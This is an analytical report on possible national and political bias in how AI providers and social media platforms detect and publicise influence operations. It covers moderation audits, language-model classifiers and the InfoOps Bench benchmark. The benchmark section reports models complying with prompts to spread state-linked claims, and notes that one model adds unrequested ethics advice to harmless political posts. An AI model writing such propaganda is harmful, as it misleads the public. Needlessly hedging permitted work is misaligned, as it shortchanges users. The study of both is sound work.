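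Researchers outside the AI industry already considered Chinese campaigns against strategic industries worth exposing. In 2022, Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, attacked the mining company Lynas over a planned rare-earths plant in Texas, then attacked two other companies after news of additional North American production. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant reported on those attacks.

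OpenAI's interests probably helped this case get a report of its own. Testing that inference would require a list of the operations OpenAI banned but didn't disclose. Even if the inference is right, the report's findings could still be true.

### Did others use the report against genuine opponents?

The accusation that China was behind local opposition predates OpenAI's report. In May 2026, Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a giant data-centre project in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government, which both denied. He had reportedly claimed that China was funnelling millions of dollars into the campaign. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that tax documents for one of the organisations, Alliance for a Better Utah, show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

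Industry groups were making similar claims in the Axios article *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. But the examples they gave Axios of foreign posts against data centres came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. The groups admitted they couldn't say precisely how many such posts came from China or its proxies.

Republican leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing in early June. Then, on the day OpenAI published its report, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the data-centre debate. His letter relied on a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, and did not mention OpenAI's findings.

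OpenAI's report therefore didn't start the campaign to blame China, but it gave the accusers a documented example. Nickel and colleagues predicted that the report would fuel the accusers' claims. X's announcement in August had a similar effect. Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* described the accounts posting about AI and energy as central to a 200,000-account operation, although they made up one in a thousand of its accounts.

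Several experts thought such claims ignored where the opposition came from. Graphika, a social media analysis company, had tracked the debate for a year. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, a Graphika analyst said American actors were leading it. The only two possible exceptions Graphika had found were a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

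Most polls support the experts. A Gallup survey found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and Fortune (2026) reported that opposition reached 75% among Democrats and about 63% among Republicans. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), opposition to local data centres in University of Pennsylvania surveys rose by 12 percentage points to 61% between early spring and August. A Harvard/MIT poll found only 32% opposed and 40% in favour, so the level of opposition seems to depend on how pollsters ask. But the rise in the Pennsylvania surveys came after X had suspended the accounts, so their 90 posts in January, which nobody engaged with, can't account for it.

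Polls can't rule out secret payments to activists, and Linvill said he couldn't rule them out either. He added that China had no need to pay anyone, because the people arguing about data centres were real people expressing opinions they actually held.

Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, agreed with the company's critics that the debate over data centres "existed already", and he saw no sign that the operators had influenced it. Even Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute told a House hearing in September that Americans "have genuine concerns" about data centres, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026).

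OpenAI was cautious in parts of its report, but it also warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), implied an effect that OpenAI had not found. A resident who speaks against a data centre at a council meeting may now be accused of repeating Chinese propaganda. OpenAI didn't make that accusation, but a company that publishes such a case can expect others to make it.

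### Customers, funders and home countries

Cybersecurity offers better evidence that commercial interests affect which threats become public. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) analysed 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which security companies wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. The study's hypothesis was that companies use public reports as advertising, so they favour reporting sophisticated attacks on organisations that can afford their services, which activists and small charities seldom can.

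Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main focus. Of 57 company reports on APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, 15 mentioned civil society. But one company's analysis of a 2016 APT28 campaign found that activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations made up 36% of the targets.

The study also found that when companies attributed attacks on civil society to a country, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88%). The independent centres named those three in only six of 17 cases. The others involved governments such as Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The centres' sample isn't neutral either, since they choose to work on threats to civil society, but it shows that there were attacks by other governments to find.

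In the tally, 86% of OpenAI's influence cases came from the same three countries, which is close to the 88%. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the 88% covers hacking rather than propaganda. The commercial motives also differ, since OpenAI doesn't publish threat reports to sell protection against influence operations. It might still prefer cases that impress American officials and customers, but nobody has tested that.

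Research funding and expertise are also uneven. In 2022, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described discussions with more than 70 investigators and other specialists from eight regions. It concluded that the investigators with the largest audience were Westerners protecting Western publics from a few hostile states. Many participants, especially in South America, Africa and Europe, thought domestic operators were the most common culprits. South American participants said it was hard to get funding to study domestic operators, and participants who worked on Africa feared that the focus on foreigners gave them a "free pass".

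These were the opinions of invited specialists, and some disagreed. Participants said that in Taiwan, for example, foreign operations deserve the attention they get. Still, if most outside experts study Russia and China, the tips AI providers receive will probably skew toward those countries too.

### Do Western operations escape?

Some Western operations have been exposed, but two American ones lasted a long time. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika described a network that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia and criticised Russia, China and Iran. It used fake news outlets and invented people with computer-generated faces. Uren (2022), in *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda*, noted that the network's methods closely resembled those of other countries' operations. Twitter and Meta removed the accounts, which had been active for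 almost five years.

The pro-Western activity spanned five years, while X suspended the Chinese data-centre accounts after two or three posts each, but this difference may not mean that the pro-Western accounts were treated leniently. The researchers thought those accounts belonged to a series of campaigns rather than one continuous operation. Hostile operations can also last for years. Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Facebook for about three years before the company exposed it in 2017. Few people saw the pro-Western accounts, and only 19% of the covert ones had more than 1,000 followers.

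In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts to turn people in the Philippines against Chinese vaccines and medical aid during the Covid-19 pandemic. The campaign began in spring 2020, later spread to other regions and ended in mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, nearly all created in the summer of 2020. X removed them almost four years later, only after Reuters asked about them.

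Reuters' sources said that Facebook detected fake accounts run by the US military in 2020 and complained privately to the Pentagon. The military replied that many of them were used for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up, and some remained active. If the sources were right, Facebook knew who was behind the accounts and negotiated instead of immediately removing and exposing all of them. It probably would not have given a Russian agency the same opportunity.

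These cases show that platforms do sometimes act against Western operations. They also suggest that platforms may give a friendly government more time and a private warning. Both operations predate ChatGPT, so they are not direct evidence about AI providers. An AI provider might treat its own government the same way, particularly if that government is also a customer, but there is no public case that shows whether one would.

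### Pressure from American politics

Since 2025, American politicians have pushed companies in different directions on influence operations, and some have accused them of censorship. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms restrict people because of their opinions or affiliations. A month later, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He asked whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech through AI.

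Earlier accusations of this kind had already damaged cooperation between social media companies and researchers. Renée DiResta has a personal stake in the dispute because she helped run the Stanford observatory's election project, one of the main targets. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she writes that X had largely stopped sharing information about influence networks with other companies by early 2024. The observatory, which later closed, found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China.

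The loss makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers counted 705,864 tweets and found that 84% received no likes. When X announced its 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in 2026, it gave no comparable figures, and Linvill had to reconstruct some of the activity from an archive.

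The risk of a censorship inquiry probably makes domestic cases riskier for an AI provider than foreign ones. A company that bans a consultancy working for an American candidate may have to explain itself at a congressional hearing, while no member of Congress is likely to complain about a ban on a propagandist in St Petersburg. This is an inference from companies' incentives. If providers are more cautious about domestic cases as a result, they could spare honest campaigners from wrongful bans, but they could also leave real American operations undetected or unpublished.

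Meanwhile, the federal government cut the offices that tracked foreign influence. Legis1 (2026), which follows Congress, reports that the FBI's foreign influence task force and the State Department's Global Engagement Center closed, and that the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center would lose some functions and pass the rest to other offices.

Tips from such offices mostly concerned foreign governments. DiResta wrote that the Global Engagement Center sent her project 15 relevant tips during the 2020 election, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. Her team considered nine of the 15 worth passing to a platform, and the platforms decided for themselves how to respond. It is unclear how many tips AI providers received from these offices. Without such tips, providers would probably catch fewer Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. Published cases might also look more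 balanced, but only because more of those countries' operations had gone unnoticed. Providers would then depend more on each other's tips and on their own priorities.

Officials have since renewed their interest in foreign influence, with a narrower focus. In February 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on foreign money in American non-profit organisations. The letters about data centres followed in June, and the hearing at which Lyman testified was in September. DiResta noted that a State Department contractor was recruiting people to analyse foreign propaganda and map networks of fake accounts, much the same work her observatory used to do.

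This attention rewards companies for exposing Chinese operations, especially those that touch on American industry or activist groups. It could also make reviewers quicker to suspect an American environmental campaigner whose arguments resemble China's. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, said he wanted to expose hidden funding and artificial amplification without restricting protected speech. The panel's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, argued that Congress should also examine President Trump's foreign business relationships. The kinds of influence officials want exposed may therefore change with the party in power.

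The public accounts of this pressure don't describe any official asking an AI provider to pursue or drop a particular case. In the same month as the House hearing, Anthropic published its case against officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American security partner. It would have had little reason to do so if providers were simply following Washington's priorities.

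## What have audits of social media moderation found?

Researchers can study, without a social media company's help, how it enforces its rules by collecting public posts and checking a few months later which accounts or comments have disappeared. They can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude, because conversations are private and a banned account leaves no public trace. Most outside evidence on uneven enforcement therefore comes from studies of social media companies, which employ similar investigators, exchange leads with AI providers and face the same accusations of political bias.

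Platforms and AI providers have similar rules on covert influence. *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024) notes that Meta removes networks for running fake accounts, whatever those accounts post. It adds that outsiders have little information about how companies find these networks or what their filters flag. Researchers could use dummy accounts to find out, but it notes that platforms often forbid them.

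The main audits have therefore examined ordinary moderation, such as account suspensions and the removal of hate speech or praise for terrorists. Many of those decisions depend on what people say, whereas a ban for covert influence should depend on deception. The audits show how a gap between groups can arise, but we can't infer from them how large the gap is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

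*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of partisan enforcement. According to a press release, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), the researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

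The researchers also examined what the two groups had shared in the month before the election. They chose 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories, and asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate how trustworthy each site was. They also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, because conservatives might not trust the fact-checkers. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the other group.

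Given that difference, a rule that ignores politics would affect Trump supporters more. Suppose a platform has a 1% chance of suspending a user for each low-quality link, whoever shares it. Someone who shares 5 links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, and someone who shares 20 has an 18.2% chance. These hypothetical rates are close to the real ones, but the match is weak evidence that Twitter was neutral, because other neutral rules would produce very different gaps. For example, suppose the platform instead suspended everyone who shared more than 15 links. If link counts were exponentially distributed within each group, with an average of 5 in the first and 20 in the second, it would suspend 5% of the first group and 47% of the second.

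The researchers found similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that the Twitter users did not represent Americans in general. He also said the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

The study can't establish Twitter's motives. It compares suspensions with sharing habits, but a user who shared unreliable news might have lost their account for spam or threats. The gap in suspension rates would also have run in the same direction if Twitter's staff had treated Trump supporters more harshly than their conduct warranted. The press release says the analyses don't rule out bias, so its statement elsewhere that the gap "should not be attributed to partisan bias" goes further than the data support.

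Even if Twitter applied its rules fairly and none of them mentioned a party, its choice of which conduct to punish could affect which party's supporters lost more accounts. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared about 1.3 million messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. A platform that punished people for spreading toxic messages might therefore suspend more liberals, while one that punished them for spreading unreliable news would suspend more conservatives.

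### When users decide what is misleading

X's Community Notes lets users propose corrections to posts they consider misleading. X shows a correction publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so a liberal fact-checker or X employee can't impose one alone.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed, and used a language model to settle disagreements between two methods. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Raters found 10.4% of those notes helpful, compared with 6.8% of the notes on posts by Democrats. Notes rated helpful appeared on 13,658 Republican posts and 5,911 Democratic ones,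 a ratio of 2.3 to one.

The researchers found evidence against two innocent explanations for this ratio. Republicans did not appear to post more on X, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394. If Democrats were overrepresented among the people writing and rating notes, that could have inflated the number of notes proposed on Republican posts, but the need for agreement across political lines should then have reduced the imbalance. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones.

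The higher success rate of notes on Republican posts is also evidence against the idea that note writers needed less evidence to challenge a Republican. Hit rates can mislead, though, and users choose which posts to examine. False claims from popular accounts probably attract more notes than equally false claims that few people read. The researchers adjusted for follower numbers when they compared success rates, but the 2.3 ratio is based on raw counts. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Twitter study, so the two results are not fully independent.

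### A gap that disappeared on YouTube

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, tried to separate politics from other reasons for moderation. They used 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos from January 2018 and checked in June which had disappeared. Comments were 79% more likely to disappear from right-leaning videos (about 4.2%) than from left-leaning ones (2.35%).

But comments on right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more likely to contain false claims. The researchers therefore used propensity scoring. For each comment, they estimated the probability, given its other features, that it came from a right-leaning video. They then compared comments from left- and right-leaning videos that had similar probabilities. In this comparison, the estimated removal rates were 2.52% on the right and 2.51% on the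 left.

After similar matching, comments were still about 50% more likely to disappear from videos by ideologically extreme channels than from those by centrist ones. More of the extreme channels in the dataset were on the right than on the left, which may help explain why conservatives thought YouTube was biased.

The study has several weaknesses. Commenters or video owners, rather than YouTube, may have deleted some of the missing comments. The political labels describe the channels that posted the videos, and many commenters may not have shared those channels' politics. With some other cut-offs for calling a channel left, right or extreme, the results showed a small bias against one side or the other. When the researchers simulated fact-checkers who were strongly biased against conservatives and corrected for that bias, the moderation appeared biased against the right.

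A follow-up, *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020), applied two definitions of fairness to the same data. YouTube did not meet the definition that required equal removal rates for left and right, but it did meet the one that required equal rates only among comments that were alike in ways that could justify removal.

The disagreement between these results is about which differences can justify removal. Most people would accept hate speech as a justification, but a fact-checker's verdict is a fair one only if the fact-checker is fair. The same problem would arise in an audit of an AI provider. Russians need VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and French users don't. If VPN use triggered reviews, many innocent Russians would face review. An auditor who compared Russian VPN users only with French VPN users might then find no gap in review rates, because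 the comparison would exclude the difference in VPN use that caused it.

### Effects on people who break no rules

Moderation can also change what people choose to post, which an audit of removals would miss. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) mathematically models a platform whose users belong to an ideological majority or minority. Some users in each group post toxic content. All users dislike toxic posts and posts from the other side, even polite ones. The platform removes toxic posts without regard to ideology.

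When a platform removes toxic posts, the remaining posts reach more readers. Suppose the majority makes up 70% of users and a polite post reaches 100 more people. A majority writer gains about 70 readers from their own side and 30 from the other, while a minority writer gains about 30 from their own side and 70 who may respond with hostility. If the groups dislike each other enough and differ enough in size, the majority writes more and the minority writes less. The platform removed none of the minority's polite posts, but an outsider might think it had suppressed the minority.

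This result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about how writers respond to approval and hostility. Bao and Liu also found that showing people more content from their own side could protect minority writers, but it would shrink the audience and might increase toxicity within each group.

The mechanism doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, since a private conversation has no audience to attack the user. But an AI provider's enforcement could still discourage innocent people. For example, Iranian exiles may stop asking for help with political writing if they hear that others have lost accounts after doing so. The provider's records would then show fewer bans of innocent exiles, even though the harm had grown.

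### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

The most detailed public review of national and linguistic bias concerns Meta's conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination, and Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to carry it out. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, examined individual cases and had access to internal data that outside researchers rarely get.

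BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew before anyone reported them. Meta failed to remove more of the violations in Hebrew than in Arabic. However, it also wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts and missed some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis.

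Much of the difference came from Meta's tools and staff. The company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Arabic dialects vary widely, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Its Arabic classifiers had probably learned from such reviewers' mistakes. On the busiest days, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta didn't have enough reviewers in either language.

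A contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after taking terms from a US Treasury Department list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers that month.

Other differences came from Meta's rules. Meta restricted praise for organisations on its list of dangerous groups, partly to comply with American law on terrorism. The lists kept under such laws focus disproportionately on organisations that identify as Muslim. Hamas was on Meta's list and governed Gaza, and the policy had no exception for praising it as a government. A Gazan who praised a public service run by Hamas could therefore break the rules in a way that an Israeli praising an Israeli ministry could not. Violations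 of this policy also carried especially heavy penalties.

BSR found no evidence that Meta or its employees intended to harm or favour either group, but it concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their right to non-discrimination. It called this "unintentional bias", meaning that policies could look neutral, or exist for legal reasons, and still affect some people differently. Meta paid for the review and supplied much of the evidence, so the finding about intent deserves some caution.

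BSR could not determine how much enforcement each language should have received, because Meta had no data on how common violations were in Israel and Palestine. BSR also considered the data it saw too weak to publish in detail. The evidence for wrongful removals is stronger than for missed violations, because reviewers can re-examine a deleted post and decide whether it broke a rule.

### What Meta changed

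Meta (2022) reported that it had launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew since the crisis. It agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, promised to study six and rejected one.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented. That count is somewhat generous, because it includes four that Meta says it was carrying out before the review, and because Meta's definition of "complete" includes recommendations it committed to implement only in part. The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect.

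Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Meta also decided not to track how often hate speech targets particular groups, citing limited resources, so it can't tell whether antisemitic or anti-Arab posts are becoming more common. It is still working on a way to report how often governments ask it to remove posts under Meta's rules.

Critics doubt that Meta's changes solved the problem. *Israel and Palestine*, a statement published by the free-expression advocacy group ARTICLE 19 after Meta's 2024 update, argued that the company was still removing too much content about Palestine and leaving up inflammatory Hebrew posts. The statement isn't an audit, and settling the dispute would require someone independent to repeat BSR's work with Meta's internal data.

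### Hamilton 68 and the search for Russian influence

Hamilton 68 was an online dashboard that tracked about 600 Twitter accounts and displayed the hashtags, topics and links they shared most. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018. Journalists often cited it as evidence that Russian bots were promoting some cause in American politics.

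The Hamilton 68 dashboard's creators began with networks of accounts that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations. They used software to select the most influential accounts and did not check every account individually. *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* (Berger, 2017) states that the list included "patriotic" pro-Russian users with little or no connection to the Russian government, and people who frequently amplified Russian media themes but might not know they belonged to a pro-Russian network.

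Hamilton 68 never published its list of accounts, but Twitter staff reconstructed it from the dashboard's requests for Twitter data. They concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to emails excerpted by the journalist Matt Taibbi in Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023). According to the Daily Dot, a review found that 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia. Racket News, Taibbi's own publication, reported that many belonged to real people in Western countries and that between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive. Yoel Roth, a senior Twitter official, thought the selection strongly favoured pro-Trump accounts, which the dashboard's creators then used to argue that Russia preferred Trump.

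Taibbi called the dashboard a fraud, and he acknowledged that the searches behind his article may have missed some material. Russian operators can also register accounts through other countries, so Russia may have controlled more than the 36 accounts registered there. But Hamilton 68's method could not show that Russia controlled the others.

The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as Russian bots. While the dashboard was still running, the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* had said that the dashboard did not "track bots". The Alliance blamed journalists and politicians for ignoring such warnings, and said it had corrected a claim that Russia was behind a campaign supporting the conservative broadcaster Laura Ingraham. It also argued that the dashboard had often focused on Ukraine, Syria and other subjects that mattered to Russia.

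Its best example was #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about the FBI. Twitter later released data showing that accounts it had linked to foreign influence operations had mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. But the Alliance itself concluded at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably a very small part of the campaign. Their participation was not evidence that the Americans using the hashtag were Russian agents or that Russia had started the campaign.

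The Alliance's defence is fair as far as its published method goes, but the method was seriously flawed as a way to identify covert operators because it selected people partly for spreading the same material as Russia. Americans who opposed strikes in Syria for their own reasons could end up on the list, and their posts would then make opposition to the strikes look more Russian. They could not object because the list was secret. The Alliance said it kept the names private to protect people from harassment, which was a reasonable concern, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the selection.

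An AI provider could make the same mistake if it used pro-Russian arguments to decide which accounts belonged to a network.

### Conduct, tools and rules at an AI provider

The platform cases point to three explanations for unequal enforcement. People in one group may break the rules more often, as the Twitter and Community Notes studies suggest. The company may detect or judge violations less accurately in some languages, as Meta did. Or the rules themselves may restrict one group more, as Meta's policy on dangerous organisations restricted Palestinians. All three can apply at once, and an AI provider would need different evidence to test each.

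To test whether Russian users run more influence operations than Kenyan users, the provider would need an estimate that doesn't rely on its past bans, such as one from a random sample of accounts. Mosleh and colleagues used the links people shared as a rough equivalent, since outsiders could rate those links without knowing whom Twitter had suspended. No comparable data on AI users is public.

Testing the tools is easier. A paired test in Russian, Swahili and English would show whether classifiers and reviewers make more mistakes in one language than another. The provider could also publish how many reviewers understand each language. BSR found the missing Hebrew classifier and the shortage of Hebrew-speaking staff without knowing how many Hebrew posts broke the rules.

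Outsiders can already examine the published rules, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's country restrictions. Those restrictions disadvantage honest Iranians, and better Persian classifiers would not change that, just as Meta's dialect routing did not change its policy on praising Hamas.

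## Do language models judge political content differently by source, country or language?

BSR could easily see that Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. A biased classifier is harder to spot than a missing one, especially if it is a language model classifying each conversation. AI providers use such models to sort far more conversations than their staff could read. If a model more readily flags writers who appear to be Chinese, or right-wing personas, more of those users' conversations will reach a reviewer, and some innocent users may lose their accounts.

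Researchers have found that many language models judge political content differently depending on its source, country or language. But they tested models that grade texts or answer users, and no public study has tested the models that flag accounts as part of influence operations.

### Which models do the sorting

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can monitor one conversation at once, each for a different harm. Their results help Anthropic decide whether to steer Claude's answer, stop it, warn the user or close the account. Anthropic did not say which versions of Claude it uses as classifiers or what instructions they follow.

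Research on Claude's political leanings is relevant to Anthropic's enforcement, but the findings can't be applied directly because fine-tuning a model for a narrow task can remove a leaning or introduce a new one.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier isn't given the written policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If most of the influence operations in its training examples were in Russian, it could learn to treat the use of Russian as a sign of an influence operation.

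OpenAI's newer tool, Safety Reasoner, takes a written policy and a piece of content and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. That should make it less dependent on old cases. But OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts, so it could have learned any leaning the experts shared. OpenAI says it uses Safety Reasoner for images, video, biology and self-harm, but doesn't mention influence operations.

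Safety Reasoner makes a fair number of mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report* gives it F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% on two general moderation datasets. F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms. A provider with scores like these could treat every country alike or make most of its mistakes in cases involving a few countries.

### The same text under a different author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a nationality label can change a model's judgement. The study used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contentious topics, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions, producing 192,000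 ratings. In one condition, the prompt didn't mention an author. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, or an AI model.

The text was the same in all ten conditions, so any consistent difference between conditions must come from the label. When the prompt named no author, the models' average agreement was above 90%, regardless of which model had written the statements. Agreement fell when the prompt said the author was from China, most of all on politics and international relations, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza.

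| Model | Change in agreement on politics and international relations when the author was "a person from China" |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 points |
| Mistral | −4.51 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points |

The effect was largest in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement fell by 6.18 points across all 24 topics. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason given in its output was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

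Germani and Spitale don't think the anti-Chinese effect reflects hostility to Chinese people. They suggest that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and then judge a statement against that position. Other results fit this explanation. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to an American. The researchers saw no anti-Chinese effect on the environment, where a Chinese author's expected position may be less distinctive. On Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements when the author was Chinese. The researchers also couldn't rule out that developers had trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects.

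If a provider's classifier made the same assumption, dissidents might suffer most. It might suspect that a Chinese supporter of Taiwanese independence or a Russian opponent of the war in Ukraine is fake because the person's views don't match the stereotype. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat a Chinese user who sincerely agrees with Beijing as a propagandist. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because a model can disagree with a statement without suspecting its author of running a covert operation.

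Even a small shift could matter if a provider reviews only the conversations with the highest risk scores. Suppose innocent users' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and a reviewer sees any conversation that scores 70 or more. The reviewer would see about 0.13% of innocent conversations. If a nationality label added 2.64 points, the size of o3-mini's shift, the share would rise to about 0.31%, so innocent people from that country would be reviewed more than twice as often.

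All four models are now well behind the best available, and the experiment didn't include Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's model showed the smallest effect on geopolitics. These results are a reason to test a provider's classifiers, but we can't use them to estimate how skewed those classifiers are.

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running an evaluation twice, with and without the source. An AI provider could similarly run its classifier with and without the user's location and check whether the result changes. It would be harder to hide a nationality that the user mentions in the conversation or that is obvious from the language.

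Labels matter in other political tasks too. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied political bias in the sources that models cite and concluded, in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, that the outlet mattered more than the article's content. A classifier that also gave more weight to the outlet might flag anyone who asked for a summary of a Russian state-media article, including a journalist who wanted to rebut it.

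### What models will write for Russia, China and Iran

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), released in July 2026, tests whether models will help to spread claims from state-linked media. The claims come from a monitoring system that collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and officials linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts specific claims, a language model scores how harmful each would be if it were false and many people believed it, and another model fact-checks them. The benchmark keeps harmful claims that the fact-checking model has not rated true, and adds 50 new ones every week.

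The researchers ask each model to write social media content supporting the claim, using four different prompts. The simplest only asks for a post, while the most manipulative tells the model to act as a news influencer or campaigner. None of the prompts includes the claim's source. The researchers count a response as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

Across 17 models, compliance ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small Mistral model. The developer mattered much more than model size. The three Anthropic models complied 9% to 13% of the time, OpenAI's three 45% to 54%, and Mistral's three 88% to 91%. Mistral's models also invented new details in more than 60% of responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but 35% of the time it removed most or all of the harmful part of the claim.

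A low score could mean that a model recognises propaganda, or just that it avoids politics. To tell which, Quelle and colleagues ran two control tests, one with 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and one with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as its military's violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. The table gives compliance for some of the models.

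| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless claims | Factual claims critical of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku's 70% score on harmless claims reflects its tendency to add unrequested advice about journalism ethics, rather than a high refusal rate. The model judging the responses counted this advice as weakening the claim. Quelle and colleagues interpret the result as general caution about political posts, which also helps to explain Haiku's low score on propaganda. That caution is a nuisance for honest users, but on this evidence it isn't aimed at one country.

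DeepSeek V4 Flash did single out China, with compliance falling from 96% on harmless claims to 18% on factual criticism of the country. Compliance also fell from 88% to 24% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But it fell only from 99% to 92% for GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it behaves.

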